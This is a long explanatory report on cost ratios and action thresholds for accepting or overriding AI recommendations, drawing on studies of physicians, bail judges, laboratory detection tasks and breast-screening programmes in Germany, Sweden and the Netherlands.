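Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes the incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Suppose the hospital aid gives a positive result, but the doctor's examination lowers the estimated risk of infection to 3%. At R = 20 the threshold is 4.8%, so the doctor should withhold the drug. If the prospect of a lawsuit doubles the cost of a miss for this doctor, the threshold falls to 2.4%, and the doctor gives the drug even though its side effects outweigh its expected benefit to the patient.

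*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines treatment instead of diagnosis. In the study, 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable a doctor's decision was in a case where a cancer patient had come to harm. The doctor had given either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and an AI had recommended one or the other.

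All three groups thought better of a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose than of one who rejected it. But a doctor who rejected that advice also departed from standard care, so isolating the effect of the AI's advice requires comparing ratings for the same dose. US adults rated the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had advised against it. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Ratings were therefore about 0.4 points higher with the AI's support for either dose. In the German samples, the AI's support made a clear difference to physicians only for the nonstandard dose and to adults only for the standard one.

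These results fit poorly with Lehner and Yeo's assumption that reviewers will punish doctors severely for misses that come from following AI. Penn State also mentions an earlier experiment in which mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. But Lehner and Yeo are considering a narrower case, in which a review has already concluded that the doctor would have found the cancer without AI. Jurors in these experiments were not told this, and they might be much harsher if they were.

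Patients can lose confidence in a radiologist before anything has gone wrong. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine getting the results of a lung cancer scan. When the radiologist recommended waiting six months, 48% chose to follow that advice if the AI recommended an immediate further scan, compared with 63% if the AI also recommended waiting. Participants did not lose confidence in radiologists who recommended more testing than the AI. Overriding an AI's positive result therefore harms the radiologist's reputation in a way that overriding a negative result does not. But people who generally prefer to avoid medical treatment disagreed more than others with a radiologist who wanted extra testing.

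Real courts may behave differently from people reading a short story online. The law on who is liable for errors involving AI is ambiguous and still changing, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2025), a systematic review. Experience may also reduce the fear. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026), a study of AI for chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it.

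### Whose costs belong in the ratio?

The choice of whose costs to count can change the treatment. Suppose that a miss does 20 units of harm to the patient and a false alarm does 1. Each course of the drug also does 1 unit of harm to other people by encouraging resistant bacteria, and the doctor expects a miss to bring a personal legal cost equivalent to 20 units.

| Costs counted | Action threshold |
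|---|---|
| The patient's | 4.8% |
| The patient's and other people's | 9.5% |
| The patient's and the doctor's legal costs | 2.4% |

A patient with a 7% risk should get the drug unless harm to other people counts. A patient with a 3% risk should get it only if the doctor's legal costs count. A patient with a 50% risk should get it regardless of whose costs count.

The case for using the patient's costs is that the patient lives with the result. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians and patients tend to judge outcomes differently, and they think the patient's view ultimately matters more. Madanay and colleagues found that patients also differ from one another. A single cost ratio will therefore be wrong for many of them. If there is time, the doctor can tell the patient the risk and let the patient set the threshold.

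But a patient's own ratio leaves out the effects on other people. Isolating a possible Covid-19 case does little for the person in isolation and may protect many others. Jacobs and colleagues noticed that their students tended to undervalue transmission when deciding about one patient, and say both of the students' Covid-19 thresholds were too high to stop an exponential rise in cases. Health economists therefore often count costs to society, including time off work. The objection is that a doctor then withholds treatment that would be good for the patient, for the sake of people who never agreed to share a decision with that patient. Withholding treatment for this reason is easier to defend as a public rule that applies to everyone than as one doctor's private judgement.

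An institution's costs include staff time and beds, which belong in the ratio because using them up harms other patients. They also include damages in lawsuits, but these mostly move money from the clinic to the injured patient, so adding them to the patient's injury counts much of the same harm twice.

Liability can still be useful if it makes a careless doctor take the patient's losses seriously. To do that, the penalty should depend on how severe the injury was and how likely it was, given what the doctor knew. If the penalty also depends on whether the doctor agreed with a machine, the doctor's cost ratio will differ from the patient's.

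A hospital can't ignore these penalties, because they affect whether its doctors use an aid and how they respond to it. But it can try to change them instead of building them into the threshold. For example, it could record the cancers that doctors found only because of the AI, as well as the ones they missed. Courts could show jurors the AI's error rates. Lehner and Yeo suggest that a doctor might be responsible for following a sound decision process, whether or not the doctor makes the final decision in every case.

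## Do people accept and override as the rule prescribes?

A doctor who follows the rule will sometimes accept a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, so a single wrong acceptance is not evidence of automation bias, which is undue deference to an automated aid. On the general ward at R = 20, a doctor with no other evidence and no check available should accept every recommendation, even though half of the positives are wrong.

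Whether a decision follows the rule depends on the chance of error when the doctor made it, so a doctor defers too much by accepting a recommendation when that chance is above the ceiling for it. A doctor in the referral unit who accepts a negative at R = 20 without further evidence defers too much, even though nine in ten such negatives will prove correct. A doctor on the ward who overrides a negative for no reason also departs from the rule, even if the patient turns out to be infected.

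*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 20 of them with novices. Researchers in this field usually define over-reliance differently, as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, the ward doctor over-relies on the aid 100 times per 1,000 patients while doing exactly what the rule prescribes.

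Raees and Papangelis also argue that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system are merely complying rather than relying on it appropriately. The expected-cost rule implies that compliance is right whenever the user has no evidence strong enough to change the decision. But an experiment in which accepting everything is the best policy can't show whether people would notice a recommendation they ought to override.

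Counting right and wrong acceptances treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and the count can mislead even when the two are equally bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction in earlier studies. People working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little. Yet when researchers counted the errors, most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people relied on it too much.

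For example, suppose an aid is right about 90 of 100 patients. A doctor accepts 85 of the correct recommendations and eight of the ten wrong ones, and so makes 13 errors. The doctor would have made only ten errors by accepting everything, even though over-reliance looks like the main problem because eight of the 13 errors are wrong acceptances.

### How much people rely and how well they choose

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of cases in which the person goes with the AI, counting only cases in which the person's own first judgement differs from the AI's recommendation. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and, in each case, chooses whichever of the two judgements has the higher expected payoff. This comparison allows for unequal payoffs.

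Suppose the doctor at first wants to treat 400 patients, and the aid then gives a negative for each of them. Half have normal blood pressure, and 1% of these have the infection. The other half have low blood pressure, and 10% of these have it. A false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 20.

| | Infected | Cost of accepting every negative | Cost of overriding every negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure (200) | 2 | 40 | 198 |
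| Low blood pressure (200) | 20 | 400 | 180 |
| All patients (400) | 22 | 440 | 378 |

The ideal doctor accepts the negative when blood pressure is normal and overrides it when blood pressure is low, at a cost of 40 + 180 = 220. The best single policy for all patients is to override every negative, at a cost of 378. Choosing case by case can therefore save at most 158.

Suppose Doctor A accepts 100 negatives from each group, as if blood pressure carried no information. Doctor A's reliance level is the ideal 50%, but the cost is 409. Doctor B accepts all 200 negatives for patients with normal blood pressure and 100 for patients with low blood pressure. Doctor B's cost is lower, at 330, even though the reliance level of 75% is too high.

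Guo and colleagues separate the two problems by calculating the best result anyone could achieve at the person's actual reliance level. The reliance loss is the gap between the ideal result and this benchmark. The discrimination loss is the gap between the benchmark and the person's actual result, and it comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Doctor A's loss of 189 is all discrimination loss, so Doctor A needs to learn which patients are at risk. Doctor B needs to accept fewer negatives, because the loss of 110 is all reliance loss.

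These policies would rank very differently by number of errors than by total cost. The ideal doctor makes 182 errors, 180 of which are overrides of correct negatives. A doctor who accepted all 400 negatives would make only 22 errors, but their total cost would be twice as high.

The method provides little information about a person who accepts every recommendation. At a reliance level of 100%, the person isn't choosing which recommendations to accept, so the discrimination loss is zero by definition, whether or not they could have told good advice from bad.

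Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was much better than they were. Participants would have done better by always following the AI than they actually did with any form of assistance, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human judgements. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

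In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI than either did alone. They also accepted its answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this over-reliance was why the AI's explanations hadn't helped. But in the re-analysis, the reliance loss was very small. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so persuading these people to trust the AI less would have gained little.

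The size of that discrimination loss is uncertain because it depends on how well an ideal decision-maker could have done. When every question or review in a dataset is different, an estimate that treats the dataset as the full distribution of cases assumes the ideal decision-maker already knows every answer. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, but they report that a stricter method, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

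The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, is the most direct test of a threshold. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants, estimated each one's probability of re-arrest, and predicted yes or no whether it would happen. No fixed rule connected the probabilities to the predictions, so participants were not all answering yes whenever the probability exceeded a fixed threshold. They also performed better when giving probabilities than when giving yes-or-no answers, so some of the loss in performance arose after they had judged the risk.

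### How far people move their criteria

Laboratory tasks allow a more exact test because the experimenter sets the base rate, the payoffs and the quality of the aid, and can calculate where a person's criterion should be. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, gave students a visual detection task modelled on controlling a production line, with warnings that varied in how informative they were. The students partly adjusted to this variation, but they kept responding to warnings that carried no information. They found these especially hard to ignore when the warning was built into the display they were judging.

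Maltz and Meyer (2001), in *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task*, found a different pattern when the task required close attention. Participants saw a red or green cue, then a brief temperature reading, and decided whether to continue production. Continuing at a dangerous temperature carried a heavy penalty. Participants tended to ignore cues of low or no validity and rely only on highly valid ones. Ignoring an uninformative cue is correct, but a weak cue should still move the criterion a little. The mere presence of cues also changed how much risk participants took overall, which the rule does not justify.

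In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, about 200 people took part online in each of four conditions in which one answer was either more likely to be correct or better rewarded. In every condition, people again moved their criteria in the right direction but not far enough to earn the most. *Reward Sensitivity and Noise Contribute to Negative Affective Bias* describes this pattern, known as conservatism, as common.

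People depart furthest from the rule when their own evidence is weak. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* tested autistic and non-autistic people at seven levels of visual contrast, with one answer more likely than the other. As contrast fell, their criteria were further from the best position, and the two groups did not differ in this. The formula for the best shift, the logarithm of the odds divided by d', helps to explain why. If one answer is three times as likely as the other, the criterion should shift by 0.55 for someone with a d' of 2 and by 2.2 for someone with a d' of 0.5. A person who shifts by about the same amount in both cases will shift far too little when the evidence is poor.

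The cost of shifting the criterion too little depends on the stakes. On the general ward, a doctor with a d' of 1.5 who uses the best criteria has a cost of 238 per 1,000 patients. If the doctor shifts only half as far from the neutral criterion as the rule prescribes, the cost rises to about 295, slightly more than the 290 for always following the aid. Most of the increase comes from the aid's positives, because the doctor now withholds treatment from three or four infected patients whom the aid had caught.

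### Using a good aid too little and a poor one badly

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) compared an aid that was better than its users with one that was worse. Eighty students in Tel Aviv looked at pictures of bars of varying length and decided whether each picture showed a faulty product. Half the products were faulty. A correct decision earned ten points and either kind of error lost ten, so R was 1.

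The students had a d' of 1.79 when working alone. One group of 40 then worked with an aid that was right 90% of the time (a d' of 2.6), and the other group with an aid that was right 70% of the time (a d' of 1.05). All the students practised with their aid for 80 trials and learned after each decision whether they had been right. During the next 200 trials, only half still got this feedback.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured how far each cue shifted the students' criteria from where they were without an aid. The best shifts in the table, and the best d' for student and aid together, follow from signal detection theory if the aid's errors are unrelated to the student's.

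| Aid | Shift after a red cue | Shift after a green cue | Best shift | Joint d' | Best joint d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, with feedback | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 90% accurate, no feedback | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 70% accurate, with feedback | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 70% accurate, no feedback | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Without feedback, students with the better aid moved their criteria about half to two-thirds as far as they should have. They did not do significantly better than they had alone, and did worse than if they had accepted every recommendation. Feedback brought their shifts close to the best values and raised their joint d' to 2.5, still slightly below the aid's own.

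The students with the poorer aid did worse than they had without it. Wiczorek and Meyer interpret this as misuse and say the students should have ignored the aid. That advice is right only if the aid added nothing to what the students could see. If its errors were independent of theirs, a cue that is right 70% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 7 to 3 and should have moved their criteria by about 0.5, which is close to the average shift they made. They should then have reached a d' of about 2.0 instead of 1.6.

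The shifts therefore can't explain most of the loss. Even with the better aid and no feedback, shifts of 0.8 and 0.6 instead of 1.2 should have lowered accuracy only from about 92% to 91%, whereas a d' of 2.0 corresponds to about 84%. Some of this gap arises because students differed widely in how much they used the aid. They may also have looked less carefully once they had an aid, or changed their criteria between pictures. The aid may also have been wrong about the same pictures as they were. As in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, telling cases apart seems to have been a bigger problem than relying on the aid too much or too little.

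The ratings gave little support to the popular explanation that people rely on an aid when they trust it more than themselves. Students who trusted the aid more after training relied on it somewhat more (a correlation of 0.31), but their confidence in their own decisions predicted neither their use of the aid nor their performance. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat the aid as a teammate, accepting some of its advice even when it is poor and contributing some judgements of their own even when the aid is better.

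### Doctors deciding from case descriptions

The students were playing for points, so their choices may be a poor guide to how doctors treat patients. *How do physicians decide to treat* tested the threshold rule with 41 participants, 39 of them practising physicians. Each participant read six short case descriptions, or vignettes, and said whether they would treat, without an automated aid.

Three vignettes described a possible pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and always gave the probability of a clot as 50%. The other three concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, where the uncertain event was a relapse. For each disease, the researchers varied the benefits and harms of treatment to give a middle, a high and a low threshold, meaning the probability above which treatment was justified. They told participants the threshold before the middle vignette.

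The study compared three versions of the threshold. The expected-utility version, which corresponds to the rule in this report, used benefits and harms from published evidence. The regret version used each participant's ratings of how much they would regret failing to treat and treating unnecessarily. A dual-process version combined the two. The last three columns of the table give the share of participants whose decision each version predicted correctly.

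| Vignette | Treated | Expected utility | Regret | Dual-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, low threshold | 100% | 100% | 90% | 73% |
| Embolism, middle | 98% | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Embolism, high threshold | 39% | 39% | 76% | 73% |
| Leukaemia, low threshold | 88% | 88% | 56% | 80% |
| Leukaemia, middle | 66% | 66% | 80% | 85% |
| Leukaemia, high threshold | 20% | 20% | 61% | 98% |

For both diseases, fewer participants treated as the threshold rose. The probability of a clot never changed, so the fall in treatment from 98% to 39% must reflect the change in benefits and harms. Across all six vignettes, the expected-utility version predicted 68% of decisions, the regret version 76% and the dual-process version 85%. In the study's statistical model, the dual-process version was clearly better than the other two, and the regret version was only marginally better than the expected-utility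 version.

The test of expected utility was weaker than these percentages suggest. In every row, the theory's success rate equals the share of participants who treated, so it must have predicted treatment every time. Even in the "high threshold" vignettes, the calculated threshold was below the probability of disease. The study therefore can't show whether participants would have stopped treating once the probability fell below the threshold. It does show that many withheld treatment when the probability was above it, including 25 of the 41 in the high-threshold embolism case.

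People in the laboratory tasks reacted too little to the stakes, but these participants, if anything, reacted too much or gave the harms of treatment more weight than the published figures did. Their regret ratings suggest the second explanation. In the high-threshold embolism case, the median participant rated the two regrets as almost equal, which implies a threshold of about 50%, the same as the stated probability of a clot. In the middle case, the median threshold was about 24%.

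The regret and dual-process versions also had an advantage because they used ratings from the same people whose decisions they were predicting. Someone who has already decided against treatment may rate unnecessary treatment as more regrettable, in which case the rating would result from the decision instead of explaining it.

The researchers conclude that physicians don't accept expected utility as the best way to decide, since 71% of participants knew the principles of decision analysis and all had been told the relevant threshold. A defence of regret requires evidence that people understand the rule's advice and still want something else, and the study provides some of this evidence. But participants saw the explicit threshold only before the middle case, and the leukaemia vignettes described the risk of relapse without giving a number. Some participants may have wanted what the rule recommends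 but estimated the risk differently.

### A judge and a risk score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) examines real decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either required a deposit of money for release (cash bail) or released the arrested person on a promise to return. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment used age and nine facts about criminal history to recommend one or the other. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

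In the report's terms, the condition is that the person would commit a new crime if released without bail, and a recommendation of cash bail is a positive. Needless bail is a false alarm, and release followed by a new crime is a miss. The data cover 1,891 first arrests, which are about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. A new crime occurred in 25% of the cases.

The judge went against the score in slightly more than 30% of cases. When they disagreed, the score was usually harsher, so the judge mostly overrode positives. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, but did not detectably change the share of wrong decisions. It also did not clearly make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to override.

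Those errors are hard to measure because nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the two randomised groups. Suppose that in each group of 1,000 people, the same unknown number would commit no new crime if released. If the judge releases 600 of those people without the score and 590 with it, the score must have led to ten more cases of needless bail, whatever the unknown number is.

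No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, so this method can only set upper and lower limits on what would have happened if one had. Within those limits, the score alone would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge's decisions did. The difference in misses was generally not statistically significant. The judge's lenient overrides therefore prevented many false alarms without a clear increase in misses.

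Whether the judge was right to override the score still depends on the costs. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested relative costs from 1 to 100 in either direction. The evidence clearly favoured the judge over the score alone if needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. This corresponds to an R of 0.56 or less and an action threshold of at least 64%. The data did not clearly favour the score at any ratio, and they don't settle the question for anyone who considers a new crime worse than needless bail.

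The costs here are also less complete than in the hospital example. The analysis assigns zero cost to imposing bail on someone who would otherwise commit a crime, which assumes that bail always prevents it. But some people pay the deposit and go free. If bail prevents only some crimes, the net cost of a miss is lower, which strengthens the case for leniency.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge would have done better to follow the score. They found such cases only among people with high scores for both missing court and new crime, together with a warning of violence. Even for them, following the score would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by only 0.4 percentage points under the most cautious assumptions. They present all these results as an illustration of the method, since the trial's full data were not yet available.

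### Inferring costs from choices

We can't infer a judge's cost ratio from the judge's decisions alone, because those decisions also depend on how likely the judge thinks a new crime is. Suppose a judge regularly releases people who have a 40% chance of committing a new crime. If the judge knows that the risk is 40%, releasing them makes sense only if R is below 1.5. But if the judge believes the risk is 20%, releasing them makes sense for any R below 4. The judge may care a great deal about new crimes but underestimate how likely they are.

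The difficulty is general, because the rule depends only on the odds of the condition multiplied by R. Anyone who halves the odds and doubles R will make the same decisions, so decisions alone can reveal only the product and can't distinguish an unusual cost ratio from a mistaken probability. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model with the same ambiguity, in which a badly placed criterion can come from misjudging the base rate, the payoffs or how similar the two kinds of case are.

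Setting the payoffs in a laboratory doesn't entirely solve the problem. In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev and Denison (2018) re-analysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a pattern was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. Each person completed four sessions of 480 trials. Neither answer had an advantage, but people significantly favoured one of them in 57 of the 68 sessions, and their preferences were fairly stable from day to day. A researcher who inferred costs from these choices would conclude that most participants thought one error was worse than the other.

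Rahnev and Denison suggest several other explanations. Some people may give the same answer whenever they are unsure. In tasks where people report whether they saw a faint signal, some may feel that a false alarm is like lying, and so attach a cost to it that the experimenter did not set. The evidence may also vary more for one kind of case than for the other. If so, the best criterion differs from the one the standard theory gives, and a person who uses it will look biased.

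One way to separate beliefs from costs is to ask people for a probability before they decide. That probability should change with the base rate but not with the payoffs. This method works only if people act consistently on the probabilities they state. Fogliato and colleagues' participants did not act consistently on theirs, so no single cost ratio could describe their choices.

Another test is to change the costs and see how far the same people move their cutoffs. Botzer and colleagues' students moved theirs much too little when the other error became the costlier one. A student who always overestimated the odds of a fault by the same factor would have set both cutoffs too low, but the ratio between them would still have been right. Misjudging the odds by a constant factor therefore can't explain the result, which suggests that the students gave the costs too little weight.

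An aid's recommendation can also change a person's costs, not just the probability. The judge in Dane County may have agreed with the score more often because it was informative, or because releasing someone against a written recommendation would look worse if that person later committed a crime. Mock jurors do blame radiologists more for missing an abnormality that an AI has flagged.

Some patterns of choice are mistakes at any cost ratio R. If a doctor treats a patient with a 5% risk but not one with a 20% risk, and the stakes are the same for both, no value of R makes both decisions right. The same is true if a doctor with no other evidence about the patients overrides an informative aid in both directions, treating some patients it recommends leaving untreated and leaving untreated some it recommends treating. To find such patterns, researchers need to know what the decision-maker knew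 about each case, which court and hospital records often leave out.

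## What do breast-screening records show about overriding AI in each direction?

Breast-screening programmes keep fuller records than most courts and hospitals. They store the AI's output, the radiologists' decision and, for each woman recalled for more tests, whether she had cancer. Here the condition is breast cancer, and acting means recalling the woman. A false alarm is a recall that finds no cancer, and a miss is a cancer that goes unnoticed until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it. The records are weakest on misses, because women who aren't recalled get no diagnosis at the time.

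### A tag before the reading and an alert after it

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study within Germany's screening programme for women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) independently. If either finds them suspicious, a consensus conference that includes both readers and a head radiologist decides whether to recall her. Radiologists at 12 sites could choose whether to use AI software. The AI group is the 260,739 women for whom at least one reader used the software.

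The software tags about 60% of examinations "normal", and the radiologist sees the tag in the worklist before reading the images. It rates another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but shows an alert, the "safety net", only after the radiologist has called the examination unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. The remaining examinations get no recommendation.

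A radiologist can therefore override a "normal" tag and send the case to consensus without any further prompt, but one who sees nothing wrong in an examination tagged highly suspicious has to look again. This suits a programme in which a miss is worse than a false alarm, because the software prompts a second look only when a decision risks a miss. Eisemann and colleagues argue that delaying the alert limits automation bias, while showing the "normal" tag early may use that bias to prevent false recalls.

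### How many false recalls for each cancer?

Radiologists sent 8,032 cases that the AI had labelled "normal" to consensus conferences, which recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. Radiologists also saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

| Recalls in the AI group | Women recalled | Cancers | Share with cancer | False recalls per cancer |
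|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "normal" | 1,905 | 20 | 1.0% | 94 |
| After an accepted alert | 541 | 204 | 37.7% | 1.7 |
| All others | 9,157 | 1,455 | 15.9% | 5.3 |
| Total | 11,603 | 1,679 | 14.5% | 5.9 |

Taken together, the recalls of women the AI had labelled "normal" were worthwhile only if the cost ratio (R) is above 94, which implies an action threshold of about 1%. Because this estimate is based on only 20 cancers, the true break-even ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 155. The recalls after accepted alerts break even at a ratio of 1.7, so almost anyone would approve of them.

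Recalls of "normal" women made up 16% of all recalls in the AI group and found 1.2% of its cancers. To judge these recalls, we have to compare their 1% yield with the threshold, which depends on R, rather than with the overall yield of 14.5%, which is an average. A programme that recalled every woman with a risk above 1% would have an average yield well above 1%, because many of the women it recalled would have much higher risks.

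R may also be higher for these women. Only 82 of the 1,905 (4%) had a biopsy, compared with 28% of the other women recalled. A false recall that ends after another scan does less harm than one that leads to a biopsy, so more false recalls may be acceptable for each cancer found.

Some recalls of women the software tagged "normal" may not have been deliberate overrides. For 152,970 women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, so the other may have raised the suspicion without seeing the tag.

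In the control group, neither radiologist saw the tag, but the software still assessed the women and would have tagged 107,164 of them "normal". The conferences recalled 1,162 of those women and found 25 cancers, or about 45 false recalls per cancer. Radiologists recalled almost the same share of "normal" women in both groups, at 1.2% with the software and 1.1% without it. But they found only 13 cancers per 100,000 "normal" women with the software, compared with 23 without it.

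These counts aren't adjusted for differences between the radiologists who used the software and those who didn't, and the difference in cancers is borderline statistically significant. Still, radiologists may have looked less carefully at images tagged "normal". Their median reading time for these was 16 seconds, compared with 30 for images with no recommendation, although the tagged images were probably also easier. If the tag did make them less careful, they would have found more cancers by ignoring it, and the ratio of 94 makes careful reading look less productive than it is.

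### The 1,156 rejected alerts

Radiologists overrode the AI's positive recommendation when they rejected 1,156 of the alerts they saw. Eisemann and colleagues could not say how many of the women involved had cancer. Some rejections may have spared a woman a false recall, or treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed her (overdiagnosis). Others may have delayed a needed diagnosis, unless the second radiologist sent the woman to consensus anyway. The researchers planned to investigate this after two to three years of follow-up.

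The same standard should apply to these rejections as to the recalls of "normal" women. If a 1% risk justifies a recall, rejecting the alerts was right for the group only if no more than about 12 of the 1,156 women had cancer. Among the women whose alerts radiologists accepted, 204 of 1,077 (19%) had cancer. Even one-tenth of that rate among the rejected alerts would mean about 22 cancers, which is above the limit. At R = 20, the threshold rises to 4.8%, so the rejections would be right with up to 55 cancers, but the recalls of "normal" women would not be worthwhile as a group.

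The standard for accepting an alert should be lower still, because acceptance leads to a consensus discussion before any recall. The discussion takes some staff time but requires nothing from the woman. These discussions led to recall for only about half of the women whose alerts radiologists had accepted.

### Leaving "normal" examinations unread

Eisemann and colleagues also simulated a policy in which the programme accepts every "normal" result without anyone reading the examination. The figures below are per 1,000 women and are adjusted for the radiologists' choice of when to use the software.

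| | No AI | AI, all examinations read | AI, "normal" ones unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Women recalled | 38.3 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| Cases sent to consensus | 111.1 | 112.7 | 89.5 |

Leaving these examinations unread would reduce recalls by 15% compared with no AI and cut the reading workload by 57%. Cancer detection would be 16.7% higher than without AI, slightly less than the 17.6% increase when radiologists read everything.

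Reading an examination has a higher break-even ratio than recalling a woman whose images already look suspicious. For each cancer found among the "normal" examinations, radiologists read the images of about 7,745 women, held about 400 consensus discussions and made 94 false recalls. If each of the two readers spends 39 seconds on an examination, the average for tagged images, the reading takes about 168 hours per cancer. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably leave these examinations unread and still recall a woman from this group if someone happened to notice a suspicious area.

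The simulation's results depend on radiologists reading the remaining images as they did before. They also can't include cancers that everyone missed in the "normal" examinations, though those would go unfound under either policy. As with the hospital aid's negatives, the programme would still have to check a random sample in case the software got worse, especially because the developer updated its AI models three times during the study.

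RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch simulation on past examinations. The AI decided whether to recall the patient when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists decided the remaining cases. The AI decided 38% of cases. This policy produced 23.6 recalls and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 when two radiologists read every case. The AI's uncertainty estimate is separate from its probability of cancer because such models are often overconfident.

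### Why a 22% yield does not prove that the threshold was too strict

In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a third independent reader alongside two radiologists. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues analysed the outcomes for 54,991 women.

| Flagged by | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers | Share of flagged women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
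|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 | 9 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 61 | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 137 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

(The flagged women add up to 5,489, the total in the study's abstract. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives 5,480. The recalls add up to 1,353, slightly more than the abstract's total of 1,348.)

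The consensus group recalled women about three times as often when one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had, yet women recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a smaller gap for invasive cancer, which was found in 13% of women recalled after an AI flag and 3.07% of those recalled after one radiologist's flag. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists relied less on the AI than on each other, and that this may have reduced the benefit of using it.

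A single recall threshold could produce both of the yields in the Swedish data, so they don't show that the group used a stricter threshold for the AI's flags. Suppose the group recalled every woman whose risk of cancer was above 3%, whether the AI or a radiologist had flagged her. If, among the women flagged only by the AI, 50 have a risk of 40%, 50 have a risk of 4%, and the rest are below 3%, the group recalls 100 women, and 22% of them have cancer. If, among those flagged by one radiologist, 100 have a risk of 3.4% and the rest are below 3%, the group also recalls 100 women, but 3.4% of them have cancer.

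Whether the threshold was too strict depends on the risk of the marginal case, the woman the group came closest to recalling but didn't. If her risk was 10%, the group should probably have recalled more women, but if it was 0.3%, the group was right to stop. The average yield is the same in both cases because it doesn't include her. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers acknowledged the recall rate may also have been low because the images showed signs of cancer that were less obvious to a radiologist.

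A low average yield is more informative because the group's threshold must be lower than the average risk of the women it recalled, if it recalled only women above that threshold. For women flagged by both radiologists but not by the AI, that average was 2.5%. This implies a cost ratio of at least 39, unless the group overestimated the risk when two colleagues agreed.

### What the extra recalls find

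Counting only the recalls that an AI adds gets closer to the marginal case. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) does this for 15,356 women in Germany, where a different AI also acted as a third reader.

| | Consensus cases | Recalls | Cancers | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 | 15.2% |
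| Two radiologists and AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 | 13.7% |
| Added by AI | 861 | 149 | 10 | 6.7% |

Of the recalled women the AI had flagged, 24.1% had cancer, but a radiologist had also flagged most of those cancers, so they would have been found without the AI. The AI led to 149 extra recalls, of which 10 (6.7%) found cancer, or about 14 false recalls per cancer. A programme deciding whether to add the AI should use the 6.7% yield and also consider the 861 extra consensus discussions. The 6.7% is an average, and the least suspicious of the extra recalls probably had a lower risk of cancer.

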